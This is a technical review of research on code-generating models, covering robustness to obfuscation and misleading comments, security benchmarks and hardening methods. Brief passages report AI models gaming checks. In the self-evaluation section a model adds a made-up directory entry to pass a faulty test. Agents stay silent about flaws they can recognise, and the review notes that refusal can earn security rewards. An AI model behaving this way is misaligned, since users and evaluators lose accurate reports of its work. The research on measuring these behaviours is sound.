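Companies often obfuscate code they want to protect, for example by replacing every name with a meaningless one and adding branches that never run. The program behaves as before but becomes much harder to read. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, asked seven models to translate HumanEval problems from C++, Go, Java or JavaScript into Python. Each model translated the original code, five kinds of obfuscated code, and obfuscated code that it had first tried to make readable again.

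The study uses two rates to judge the restoration step. The rescue rate is the share of tasks that restoration recovered, out of those the model solved from the original code but not from the obfuscated code. The degradation rate is the share of tasks that restoration broke, out of those the model solved from both versions. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Original | Obfuscated | Restored | Rescue rate | Degradation rate |
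|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9 | 90.0 | 86.8 | 69.8 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3 | 90.5 | 88.3 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5 | 73.0 | 60.7 | 55.5 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8 | 59.6 | 61.8 | 58.3 | 27.6 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.1 | 48.9 | 41.0 | 32.2 | 33.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 53.9 | 67.2 | 56.5 | 53.7 | 32.6 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 16.8 | 15.2 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 95.2 |

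Obfuscation barely affected the two strongest models, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B lost 12 points. Restoration lowered the pass rate for every model except Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. It could also introduce errors. In one Java program that adds up an array, the restored loop stopped one item early.

Wen and colleagues subtract the degradation rate from the rescue rate and get a "net effect" of +61.4 points for GPT-4.1, although restoration reduced that model's pass rate from 90.0 to 86.8 per cent. The subtraction is misleading because the two rates apply to groups of very different sizes. If 5 per cent of tasks failed because of obfuscation and 88 per cent survived it, restoration would recover about 3.5 per cent of all tasks and break about 7.4 per cent. The researchers suggest using the obfuscated code first and trying restoration only if the result fails its tests, which avoids most of this loss.

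Some of the pass rates should be read with caution. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B scored 13 points higher on obfuscated code than on the original, which is hard to explain as robustness. It is a reasoning model, and the 2,500-token output limit may have cut off some of its answers. HumanEval's Python solutions are also public, so a model could have matched a problem to a memorised solution and reproduced it without analysing the obfuscated program.

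Comments can also mislead a model, even though they don't affect what the program does. In *TREAT*, misleading comments caused the largest drop of any change, 20.0 per cent. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Comment Traps*, studied commented-out code, which a programmer has disabled by turning it into a comment. They found it in 13 per cent of Python files from 6,403 popular repositories.

The researchers collected 1,000 files in which CodeQL, an automatic code checker, had found a defect. They removed the defective lines and asked Copilot and Cursor, an AI code editor, to fill the gap. Some prompts included the removed lines in a nearby comment. They tested each tool with GPT-4o and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models.

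Without the defective comment, between 394 and 589 of the 1,000 completions contained the original defect. Adding the comment raised the count by 21 to 25 per cent on average, depending on the tool and model. The largest increase was 58.17 per cent, from 416 defects to 658, when Copilot used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the comment was three lines below the gap. Defect-free comments of the same length led to fewer defects than the defective ones, so the content of the comment mattered as well as the presence of extra text. When the second half of each defective comment was deleted, the tools still produced more defects than with no comment, which suggests that they did more than copy the comment.

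Adding the instruction "Do not refer to the commented-out code" reduced the number of defects by 5 to 22 per cent, which Huang and colleagues consider insufficient. But these percentages are calculated from all defects, including those that would have occurred without the commented-out code. With GPT-4o, Copilot produced 394 defects without the commented-out code, 567 with it, and 471 with both it and the instruction, so the instruction eliminated more than half of the increase. The corresponding numbers for Cursor with GPT-4o were 426, 499 and 390, so the instruction eliminated more than the whole increase. The instruction may simply have reduced defects in general, and the experiment didn't test it without the commented-out code.

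Comment traps are also a debatable measure of robustness, because commented-out code can be a reasonable clue to what the programmer wants, and a model that ignored all comments would miss useful information. The experiment does show that a model can carry a defect from a comment into working code, which matters to users whether or not the model had a good reason to follow the comment.

### Defences and their effect on accuracy

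One early defence replaces every variable name in the input with the same placeholder before the model processes it. Renaming variables then can't affect the output, but the model also loses the information in the names, so its accuracy falls. Yang and colleagues describe a milder version that removes only names that look out of place and balances robustness and accuracy better. Neither version protects against dead code or restructured loops.

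The placeholder method would probably harm a code generator's performance more than a classifier's, since a generator has to write code that uses the names. Wen and colleagues describe a binary search whose variables `low`, `high` and `mid` were renamed `a`, `b` and `c`. GPT-4.1 mistranslated the loop condition, but translated it correctly when the original names were restored.

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the input. During training, the model sees each example together with a harmful variant of it, and has to give the correct answer to both. In the standard form, training looks for weights θ that minimise

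$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L_\theta(x,y) + \max_{x' \in S(x)} L_\theta(x',y)\right]$$

where L is the model's error on input x with correct answer y, and S(x) is the set of harmless variants of x. The second term is the error on the worst variant. Finding the true worst variant is usually too expensive, so in practice training uses the worst one that a quick search finds. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that training against weak, cheap attacks can be enough to defend against stronger ones.

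Making a model more robust doesn't always make it less accurate. Yang and colleagues report that two forms of adversarial training, SAT and SPACE, improved both robustness and accuracy. SPACE alters the numbers that represent each token inside the model, so it can use gradients without searching for a real variable name that has the same effect. Accuracy may have improved because the altered examples served as extra training data and made the model rely less on names.

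Nothing in the review shows either the placeholder result or the double improvement on a large code generator. Liu and colleagues come closest, having fine-tuned generators of 1 to 7 billion weights on randomly altered prompts. This method is simpler than adversarial training because it involves no search for harmful variants. Compared with fine-tuning on unaltered prompts, it usually reduced the relative drop by about 4 to 6 per cent and lowered pass@1 by about 1 to 3 per cent, although accuracy improved in a few cases.

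A loss of 1 to 3 per cent is too small to establish for any one model on the study's 161 HumanEval problems, so the evidence for it is how consistently it appeared across models. The 198 fine-tuned models are not 198 independent confirmations, because they all derive from five original models, one of them used at two levels of numerical precision. The altered test prompts used the same types of change as the training prompts, so the gains may not extend to other types.

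For larger models, the available evidence compares only models that have had no robustness training. The two strongest models in the obfuscation study lost little or nothing, but Opus 4.5 had the largest single drop in the agent study. Neither comparison shows what a large generator would lose from robustness training. To find out, an evaluator would have to train one model with and without altered examples, then compare the two versions on original tasks and on types of change left out of training.

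## Measuring whether the generated code is secure

The standard catalogue of software flaws is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the American organisation MITRE maintains. Each type of flaw has a number: CWE-78, for example, covers programs that let outside input run as an operating-system command, and CWE-862 covers programs that fail to check whether a user is allowed to do something. Evaluators use the numbers to choose tasks and sort results, but they still need a way to decide whether a particular program contains a flaw.

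### One task from request to verdict

The Last Secure Code Benchmark, which Wu and colleagues published in October 2026, includes a Java application that mounts disks on a server. For one task, the researchers deleted the file that does the mounting and had the agent rewrite it from a 322-line specification that doesn't mention security. The new file has to run the command `mount -t <fsType> -o <options> <sourcePath> <targetPath>` with values from stored records.

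There are two obvious ways to start the command, shown here in simplified form:

```java
// One string, which a shell interprets
new ProcessBuilder("sh", "-c", "mount -t " + fsType + " -o " + options
    + " " + sourcePath + " " + targetPath);

// A list of separate arguments
new ProcessBuilder("mount", "-t", fsType, "-o", options, sourcePath, targetPath);
```

Both versions work for an ordinary disk. But if somebody stores the path `/data; echo HELLO`, the first version also runs `echo HELLO`, because a shell treats the semicolon as a separator between commands. It would also run a command that deletes files if the path contained one. The second version doesn't use a shell, so `mount` receives the whole text as a single path.

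When the agent finishes, a separate container rebuilds the application and runs tests that the agent never saw. Twelve functional tests check that mounting works. Three security tests store paths like the one above, request a mount and check for the output of the injected command. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 wrote the string version, which passed the functional tests but still allowed command injection. Claude Fable 5 and the other three models wrote the list version, which passed all the tests.

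### Analysers, reviewers and executable tests

A static analyser reads a program without running it and looks for patterns that usually indicate a flaw. It is practical to use on thousands of programs, but it only recognises the patterns in its rules. In *CWEval*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) examined a rule from the analyser CodeQL that looks for unsafe ways of checking a web address. The rule missed two insecure programs because their code differed slightly from the pattern, and it wrongly flagged a secure program.

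Such errors can greatly change a result. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, cite an earlier test of Copilot's code in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46 per cent of samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84 per cent. Results also differ between analysers. Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *RiskyPy*, ran Bandit and Semgrep on the same 101 programs by the small model Qwen3-4B. Bandit flagged nothing in 9.9 per cent of the programs, and Semgrep flagged nothing in 32.7 per cent. Neither reported a missing permission check in any program, probably because a general rule can't determine who is supposed to have permission.

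A reviewer who understands a program's purpose can notice a missing permission check, but reviewers are slow and inconsistent. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues asked three experienced Python programmers whether 30 generated programs worked as specified, and the number each rejected ranged from 3 to 24. They were judging functionality, but there is little reason to expect reviewers to agree more about security.

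Models can review code faster. In *SoK*, two models judged whether working programs followed the secure-coding rules relevant to a particular attack, and one of them also settled their disagreements. The researchers compared the verdicts with the results of real attacks. In 287 cases the program followed the rules and the attack still succeeded. One program, for instance, had to keep line breaks out of a web header, but it only checked that the header's value was valid UTF-8 text, which can contain line breaks. In another 1,100 cases the program hadn't followed the rules but the attack failed, sometimes because the program used a sound defence that the rules didn't list.

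An executable security test attacks the running program and observes what happens, so the result doesn't depend on how the defence is written. A successful attack proves that the program is vulnerable, but a program that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to others, and most benchmarks test each program for only one or a few weaknesses.

Some security tests are only text searches. Wu and colleagues took most of their vulnerabilities from an existing collection, CVE-Factory, but had to replace its tests because many looked for a keyword or an error message in the source code. An agent could pass some of them by adding a comment. The researchers therefore ran each new test on the vulnerable program with the lines of the official fix pasted in as comments. The comments didn't change the program's behaviour, so a valid test would still fail it.

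### Why a program that does nothing can look secure

Broken code can raise the share of programs that pass security tests. For example, an attack on a mounting service fails if the service never mounts anything. An evaluator therefore has to combine security with functionality, and there are two common ways to do this.

Suppose a model writes n programs for a task, c of them pass the functional tests, and s pass both the functional and the security tests. Secure-pass@k is the probability that at least one of k programs passes both:

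$$\text{secure-pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The other measure is the rate of secure programs among the working ones, which *SoK* writes as secure@pass_k. It draws the k programs only from the c that work:

$$\text{secure@pass}_k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{c-s}{k}}{\binom{c}{k}}\right]$$

A task with fewer than k working programs has no defined value here, so it has to be left out of the average.

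The measures can differ widely, as in this invented set of results. The model wrote five programs for each task, and every broken program happened to pass the security tests.

| Task | Pass functional tests | Pass security tests | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Twelve of the 15 programs pass the security tests, but only four of those 12 also work, so it would be misleading to report that 80 per cent are secure. Secure-pass@1 is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0)/3, or 27 per cent. The rate among working programs is (0.4 + 1)/2, or 70 per cent, because task C has no working programs and is left out. If the programs are pooled instead of averaged by task, 4 of the 7 working programs are secure, or 57 per cent, so evaluators have to state which method they used. For k = 2, secure-pass@2 is (0.7 + 0.7 + 0)/3, or 47 per cent, and the rate among working programs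 is (0.7 + 1)/2, or 85 per cent.

Secure-pass@1 is the more useful figure for choosing a model, since it measures how often a user gets a program that is both usable and safe. Larger values of k are harder to justify for security than for correctness, because a user can run functional tests to find the one program in ten that works, but those tests won't identify the secure one.

Users can judge how far to trust code that has passed its functional tests from the share of working programs that are secure. This rate can be misleading when a change to the model or prompt breaks programs, because it excludes the broken ones. In *SoK*, having GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini criticise and revise its own code raised the rate from 71.3 to 95.8 per cent on one benchmark, while secure-pass@1 fell from 60.5 to 57.1 per cent.

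### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

Wu and colleagues built their 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities, turning each into a function task, a file task and a repository task. They took 115 of the 150 from the public record of known vulnerabilities. Security experts adapted the other 35, all in Java, from flaws in their companies' software. The tasks cover seven programming languages and 24 CWE types.

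The researchers deliberately chose hard cases. They started with 1,177 public vulnerabilities and kept the 536 that belonged to MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses and could be turned into tasks of all three sizes. They scored the difficulty of each one with

$$D = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\text{pct}(\text{files changed by the fix}) + \text{pct}(\text{lines changed}) + \text{pct}(\text{size of the repository})\right]$$

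where pct is the percentile rank among the 536. They then took the hardest cases in each language while making sure that every weakness type was represented. After validation, the experts picked the final 150, balancing the languages and favouring the weaknesses that are most severe in each.

An agent called Qwen3.8-Max wrote the specifications without seeing the official fixes. A second review pass, with access to the fixes, removed any sentence that revealed the fix or required the vulnerable design, and the experts checked the result. In the final trial, the official fix had to pass both sets of tests and an empty solution had to fail both. The empty solution passed at least one set in eight tasks, mostly because a service that couldn't start also couldn't be attacked, and the researchers withdrew the vulnerabilities concerned.

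All figures in the table are percentages. The last column gives the share of the 150 vulnerabilities for which the agent passed both sets of tests at all three sizes.

| Agent's model | Working | Working and secure | Secure among working | Secure at all three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1 | 24.7 | 27.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 8.0 |
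| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 | 21.3 | 24.5 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 6.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 2.0 |

Kimi-K3 completed the most tasks but produced secure code for the fewest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has a low secure-pass@1, but because it produced less working code. The code that did work was secure about as often as that of GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol are effectively tied for first place. Claude Fable 5 secured 113 of the 450 tasks and GPT-5.6-Sol secured 111, with 62 in common, so each secured about 50 that the other didn't. Each score is also less certain than it would be with 450 independent tasks, because every vulnerability appears in three of them. The 95 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5 is somewhere between 4 percentage points either way, roughly what it would be if all the results were independent, and about 7, if the three tasks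 for each vulnerability always had the same outcome.

Agents did best on flaws that a local check can prevent. They secured 34.3 per cent of memory-safety tasks, many of which need only a check that a list isn't empty or an index isn't too large. They secured 2.4 per cent of tasks on server-side request forgery, where an outsider makes the server fetch something for them, and 0.7 per cent of tasks on preventing the exposure of private information.

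In one of the forgery tasks, the agent must write a function that fetches the content at an address, including addresses of files on the server's own disk. All six models wrote a function that would return any file to the user, including the system's password file. The official fix restricts reading to one directory, a restriction that isn't in the specification.

An agent should be able to infer the unstated security requirement in this task, since no sensible owner would want a public service to hand out system files. A task may be incompletely specified, like the SWE-bench tasks whose tests checked for unstated details, if the right policy depends on the organisation, such as which employees may see a record. For 252 of the 450 tasks, no model produced a secure solution, and an independent audit could establish how many of those depend on a rule that an agent had no way to infer.

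Memorization may have hurt the agents' results. Wu and colleagues audited 20 failed attempts per model and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code, including the vulnerability. Some of Claude Fable 5's attempts also failed because Anthropic's safety filter rejected them, which has little to do with secure programming.

### What the 25.1 per cent doesn't say about ordinary code

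The three-quarters figure includes code that didn't work, so it isn't the share that was vulnerable. Claude Fable 5 produced working but vulnerable code in 297 of 450 tasks, or 66 per cent. More importantly, neither figure can be generalised to all agent-written code, because every task concerns a place where a serious flaw is known to be possible, and the selection favoured complicated cases. Much ordinary code, such as code that formats a date or lays out a page, offers few opportunities for serious flaws. Estimating the rate for ordinary code would require a random sample of the tasks people give to agents.

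The benchmark can't show that agents are worse than human programmers either. Each vulnerability was already in existing software, so the original code would score zero on every task. A fair comparison would need people to attempt the same tasks from the same specifications.

The figure could also be too favourable, because the security tests check for one known vulnerability and a program that passes might contain another flaw. This is especially true in repository tasks, where the agent writes thousands of lines. The figure also depends on the prompt, which never mentions security. When the researchers added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6-Sol's rate rose from 24.7 to 46.2 per cent.

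### Why other benchmarks give different rates

Peng and colleagues' CWEval has 119 short tasks in five languages, each requiring a single function. Writing a function that works is easy by design, and the task description often makes the security risk visible, for example by noting that a value comes from a user. *BaxBench* (2025) combines 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks into 392 tasks, each requiring a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. *SecRepoBench* (2025) is closer to Wu and colleagues' function tasks, because the agent completes code inside a real repository and the result undergoes both functional and security tests.

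The table gives one result from each of the four benchmarks with comparable figures, in percentages.

| Benchmark | Model | Working | Working and secure | Judge of security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 84.9 | 60.5 | Attack inputs |
| BaxBench | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 52.6 | 34.2 | Attacks on the running application |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 25.1 | Attacks on the running program |
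| RiskyPy | Qwen3-4B | 57.4 | 3.0 | Bandit |

The first two rows, from *SoK*, show the same model on different tasks. Its secure-pass@1 is much lower on BaxBench, mainly because it often failed to build a working backend. Among working programs, the secure share was similar, at 71.3 per cent on CWEval and 65.0 per cent on BaxBench. On the Last Secure Code Benchmark, the agents usually produced working code, but it was often insecure.

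GPT-5.6 Sol was also tested on both CWEval and the Last Secure Code Benchmark. On CWEval, Santos de Moura and colleagues found a gap of 13 points between the share of its code that worked and the share that was also secure. On the Last Secure Code Benchmark the gap was 64 points. The model ran as an agent only on the Last Secure Code Benchmark, but an agent scaffold is unlikely to explain the larger gap, since in *SoK* the Codex scaffold raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's secure-pass@1 on CWEval to 91.6 per cent. Better explanations are that the newer benchmark selects harder tasks and that its security risks are less obvious.

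RiskyPy's 3.0 per cent is low mostly because of how Chenail-Larcher and colleagues chose the prompts. They kept a prompt only if a small model could solve it and Bandit or Semgrep found a flaw in GPT-4o-mini's answer, then used the same analysers to test other models. With Semgrep as the security check, 19.8 per cent of Qwen3-4B's programs were both working and secure. GPT-5.1 was used to assess whether the programs worked. The absolute rates mean little, but the benchmark can still help a researcher compare versions of a small model that would fail almost every BaxBench task.

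In 2021, Pearce and colleagues used CodeQL and manual inspection to check programs that Copilot generated for security-relevant tasks, and found roughly 40 per cent of them vulnerable. Current benchmarks test different models on different tasks and assess the code differently, so this figure can't serve as the start of a trend.

To measure a trend, researchers have to run old and new models on the same tasks, as Santos de Moura and colleagues did with CWEval. They tested 32 models from seven developers with 100 programs per task. Each developer's newest main model wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first model in its series. The gap in percentage points between working code and code that is also secure can stay the same despite such progress. Google's gap was 28 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, barely different from Gemini 1.5 Pro, but working code rose from 69 to 94 per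 cent, so the secure share of working programs rose from about 55 to 70 per cent.

Security also varies by weakness, which overall scores do not show. Almost every model failed to remove line breaks from text written to a log, which lets an attacker forge log entries. On most of the 16 weaknesses that the researchers examined closely, GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini. Results also depend on the programming language. When programs had to verify a digital signature, 73 per cent of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4 per cent of the Python ones, because the Python library requires the programmer to name an algorithm. An evaluator should therefore test models on the languages and weaknesses relevant to the intended use, and repeat the test after every model update.

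### Agents that copy flaws from existing code

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tests whether security flaws in existing code make an agent more likely to write new ones. It gives agents identical tasks in pairs of repositories that differ only in the security of related code. The benchmarks above don't vary the surrounding code.

The first experiment had 96 tasks, each asking for a new web backend in a folder next to other finished applications that the agent didn't need for its task. Compared with an empty folder, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of backends that both worked and were secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. With 288 runs per condition, a change of this size in a single agent could be due to chance. But the changes went in the same directions for all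 three agents, and for GPT-5.6 Sol the difference between secure and insecure neighbours was 12.5 points.

The second experiment used 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory flaw had once existed and similar code appeared elsewhere in the project. The researchers made the similar code secure in one copy of the project and insecure in the other, for example by keeping or removing a check on the length of some data. The agents then had to fill in the missing function.

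| Model | Effect of insecure similar code |
|---|---|
| Smallest drop among five models | 25.0 points |
| Average drop | 35.4 points |
| Largest drop (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 49.0 points, from 91.0 to 42.0 per cent |

A solution counted as working if the project compiled, and as secure if one known attack no longer crashed it, so the absolute rates are not secure-pass@1 in the usual sense. A function that compiled but did nothing useful could have passed both tests. Because this was possible in both copies, the drop is more trustworthy than the rates. The drop is also specific to projects that contain similar code. Of the 804 vulnerabilities the researchers searched, 253 had a close enough match, and they used 20 of the roughly 50 they reviewed by hand.

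The agents seem to have copied particular patterns rather than become careless in general, because flaws in neighbouring applications had no consistent effect when they were of types that couldn't occur in the new backend. Instructing agents to follow the repository's existing style, which developers often have good reasons to do, strengthened the influence of both secure and insecure code. It also widened GPT-5.6 Sol's gap in the C and C++ projects to 55 points.

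Sun and colleagues also asked three of the agents whether the vulnerable code they had just written contained any bugs. The agents identified the flaw in 64 to 76 per cent of cases, but they had rarely mentioned it before being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 had warned the user in 11.8 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never had. A review step would therefore catch many of these flaws, but the experiment included only code known to be vulnerable, so it doesn't show how often an agent would wrongly flag secure code.

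## Making generated code safer and what it costs

Hardening is any change to a model, its prompt or its decoding that aims to make the generated code more secure. Methods that change only the prompt work with any hosted model, while the others need access to the model's token probabilities or weights. A useful method has to raise secure-pass@1, not just the security rate, which also rises when programs break.

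### Security instructions and retrieved guidance

The simplest method is to add a sentence to the prompt asking for secure code. This nearly doubled GPT-5.6-Sol's secure-pass@1 on the Last Secure Code Benchmark, but other models have responded very differently. In *DEEPGUARD* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an instruction raised the rate from 61.88 to 70.24 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B but lowered it from 69.59 to 62.29 per cent for the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) tested a one-line reminder in Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running the open model Qwen3.6. The reminder added between 0.2 and 2.2 points, and none of the gains was statistically significant.

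A general reminder doesn't specify what the model should check. Guo and colleagues tested more specific guidance on tasks where the agents wrote working but vulnerable code in 27.5 per cent of runs. Adding all 218 secure-coding principles from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, lowered the rate only to 24.2 per cent, and adding just the relevant ones lowered it to 23.3 per cent. Neither change was significant. Principles rewritten for the kind of code at hand reduced the rate to 16.7 per cent. For example, the OWASP principle "Validate data length" became an instruction to limit the number and size of entries whenever code adds a caller's data to a shared, long-lived store. Guidance written for the individual task reduced the rate to 6.9 per cent, but only somebody who already knows about the vulnerability can write it.

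Retrieval is meant to find the relevant guidance automatically. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) used each task's description to search the CWE catalogue and added the five closest entries to the prompt. It tested this on CWEval, where 29.2 per cent of the working programs that four open models wrote without guidance failed the security tests.

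The table gives average percentages for the four open models, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the last column. CodeGuarder retrieves examples of vulnerable and repaired code. AutoGen pairs the coding model with a reviewing model, and SecGent is the researchers' own method.

| Method | Working | Secure | Both | Both (Sonnet 5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 73.0 | 54.2 | 51.7 | 81.2 |
| Retrieved CWE entries | 69.5 | 70.4 | 61.9 | 86.6 |
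| CodeGuarder | 60.1 | 59.6 | 51.9 | 69.6 |
| AutoGen | 79.1 | 62.4 | 59.1 | 87.9 |
| SecGent | 79.6 | 76.9 | 71.6 | 92.1 |

Retrieving CWE entries made the open models' code more secure but less likely to work. About four-fifths of the loss came from one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, whose share of working programs fell from 76.5 to 65.4 per cent. Sonnet 5.5 improved on both measures.

One task shows how a program can lose function. It asks for code that stores user-supplied values in the header of a web response, where an attacker could use a line break to add header lines. With the retrieved guidance, Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote programs that blocked line breaks, but four of the five also rejected ordinary lists of preferred languages because they accepted only a single language code. Blocking line breaks didn't require this restriction.

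### Self-evaluation

SecGent combines retrieval with tests and repairs. Task descriptions rarely mention the security weaknesses that the code might contain, so a model first sketches an insecure solution to help find the matching CWE entries. With this sketch, a rewritten catalogue and a ranking step, the right entry is among the top five for 89.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 47.1 per cent for a direct search. A model then writes one functional test and one security test before the coding model writes the program from the task and the retrieved entries. If a test fails, the coding model can try to repair the program up to twice. SecGent keeps a repair only if it passes a test that the previous version failed and still passes every test that version passed.

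Repairs account for less than half of the improvement. They raised the share of programs that were both secure and working from 72.3 to 77.1 per cent for Gemma-4-26B and from 89.4 to 92.1 per cent for Sonnet 5.5. For the other three models, they raised it by less than 2 per cent.

The repairs also improved function more than security. Of the 71 programs that became both secure and working, 66 hadn't worked before. Another 11 programs got worse, mostly because of faulty or incomplete tests. One task was to list a directory's contents. A generated test wrongly required the directory's own name to be in the list, so the model added a made-up entry to pass the test.

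### Principles kept between agent sessions

An agent that has fixed a flaw may write the same kind of flaw in its next session. Guo and colleagues studied this with 14 task sequences. After seeing which security tests their code had failed, the agents fixed 85.7 per cent of the vulnerabilities. When they were later given another task prone to the same type of flaw, they introduced it in 26.7 per cent of runs, about as often as agents that had never seen the earlier failure. Asking the agents to leave themselves a note about the fix reduced the rate to 15.0 per cent.

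PRECEPT gives the agent a library of security principles, with an index in the instruction file that the agent reads at the start of each session. The library starts with published guidance, and PRECEPT revises it in a loop:

1. The agent attempts 507 training tasks.
2. Separate copies of the model look for the cause of each failure. A principle may be missing, unread, wrongly applied or so strict that the code rejects valid input.
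3. They draft a revision that specifies where a principle applies, what the code must check and what it must still allow.
4. New runs compare the old and revised libraries. PRECEPT keeps a revision if the runs show a gain and the share of working code isn't clearly more than 3 points below the agent's rate without a library.

The recurrence rate fell to 11.5 per cent with the final library. On 129 test tasks from problem families left out of training, Codex's secure-pass@1 rose from 41.7 to 50.6 per cent, while its pass rate stayed at about 51 per cent. Secure-pass@1 rose by about 11 points for the other two agents, and their pass rates rose slightly.

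The comparison with the agents' own notes favours PRECEPT, because each note covers one fix, while the library contains lessons from hundreds of tasks, including tasks with the same types of flaw. More than half of Codex's overall gain also comes from ten tasks involving a single weakness, the failure to limit how much data a program will store. Its secure-pass@1 on these tasks rose from 0 to 68 per cent. On 48 tasks from real repositories, the library left secure-pass@1 unchanged at 6.9 per cent. Avoiding about half of the failures that the researchers examined there would have required knowledge of the project's own security rules.

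### Guided decoding

CoSec trains a second, usually smaller model on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, and runs it alongside the model that writes the code. At each step both models compute probabilities for the next token, and CoSec shifts the choice towards tokens that the security model rates as safer. The code-writing model's weights don't change.

*Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that CoSec lowered average secure-pass@1 across eight open models from 44.3 per cent without hardening to 36.6 per cent on CodeGuard+, a benchmark that tests the same programs for both function and security. Huang and colleagues found a loss of 6.5 points on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B but gains of about 2 points on two other models. A small security model may miss clues in complicated code, and shifting individual tokens can also penalise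 harmless code.

Constrained decoding enforces explicit rules, for example by forbidding the name of an unsafe function. It needs no retraining, but *SoK* points out that the rule has to be expressible in tokens. A requirement to check the permissions of the right user would be hard to express this way.

### Trained prefixes, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

SVEN steers a model towards secure code with a prefix, a short series of vectors that the model processes along with the prompt. It trains the prefix on pairs of vulnerable and fixed programs and leaves the model's weights unchanged. SafeCoder adds secure-coding examples to ordinary instruction training, which changes the weights.

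DeepGuard fine-tunes the model with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and most earlier methods take their training signal from the last one. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer of Seed-Coder-8B and found that signs of vulnerable code were clearest in the middle-to-upper layers and weaker near the end. DeepGuard therefore combines several upper layers and trains an analyser to give each program a security score s between 0 and 1. For each pair of programs, training minimises

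$$L = L_{\text{gen}} + w_1 \max\left(0,\ \Delta - (s_{\text{secure}} - s_{\text{vulnerable}})\right) + w_2\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

where L_gen is the error in predicting the secure program and the weights w₁ and w₂ set the balance. The middle term is positive until the secure program's score exceeds the vulnerable one's by a margin Δ. The last term penalises predictions that differ from the original model's, which helps to preserve its programming ability. During generation, DeepGuard scores the prompt once and then makes tokens associated with secure code slightly more likely throughout.

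The table gives Huang and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, in percentages.

| Method | Working | Secure among working | Secure-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 91.00 | 76.47 | 69.59 |
| Security instruction | 85.41 | 72.93 | 62.29 |
| CoSec | 82.06 | 76.85 | 63.06 |
| Constrained decoding | 88.82 | 80.13 | 71.18 |
| SafeCoder | 63.94 | 82.34 | 52.65 |
| SVEN | 83.00 | 84.90 | 70.47 |
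| DeepGuard | 86.65 | 93.21 | 80.76 |

DeepGuard leads SVEN by 10 points, but SVEN broke so many programs that it barely improved on the original model. DeepGuard also broke some programs. It improved on the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B by 11 to 12 points, but on the original DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B by less than 2 points.

The effect of reinforcement learning on security depends on what the training rewards. If it rewards only the absence of vulnerabilities, a model can succeed by refusing the task, and *SoK* warns that training can fail to distinguish such refusals from secure coding. Rewarding only programs that pass both functional and security tests would avoid this. One system in the survey, PurpCode, uses reinforcement learning to teach explicit security rules. The comparisons by Huang and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues don't include a reinforcement-learning method,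 so they can't show how the gains and losses from reinforcement learning compare with those from fine-tuning or editing.

### Model editing

Model editing changes a small part of a model's weights to replace a specific behaviour. Sun and colleagues used 710 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, taking from each pair the code just before the flaw and the first 50 tokens of the secure version that should follow it. One editing method, UltraEdit, calculates the weight changes directly, without repeated training. Another, DINM, identifies the neurons most involved in the behaviour and adjusts them.

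On LLaMA3.1-8B, DINM raised the share of programs in which CodeQL found no flaw from 68.6 to 81.2 per cent, but cut Pass@1 on HumanEval from 38.1 to 24.0 per cent. UltraEdit raised the share less, to 71.9 per cent, with Pass@1 at 38.9 per cent. The security scores come from only 24 prompts, and the 95 per cent interval for the original model runs from 44.0 to 93.2 per cent. A gain on a single model is therefore weak evidence, although DINM raised the average score of five of the six models.

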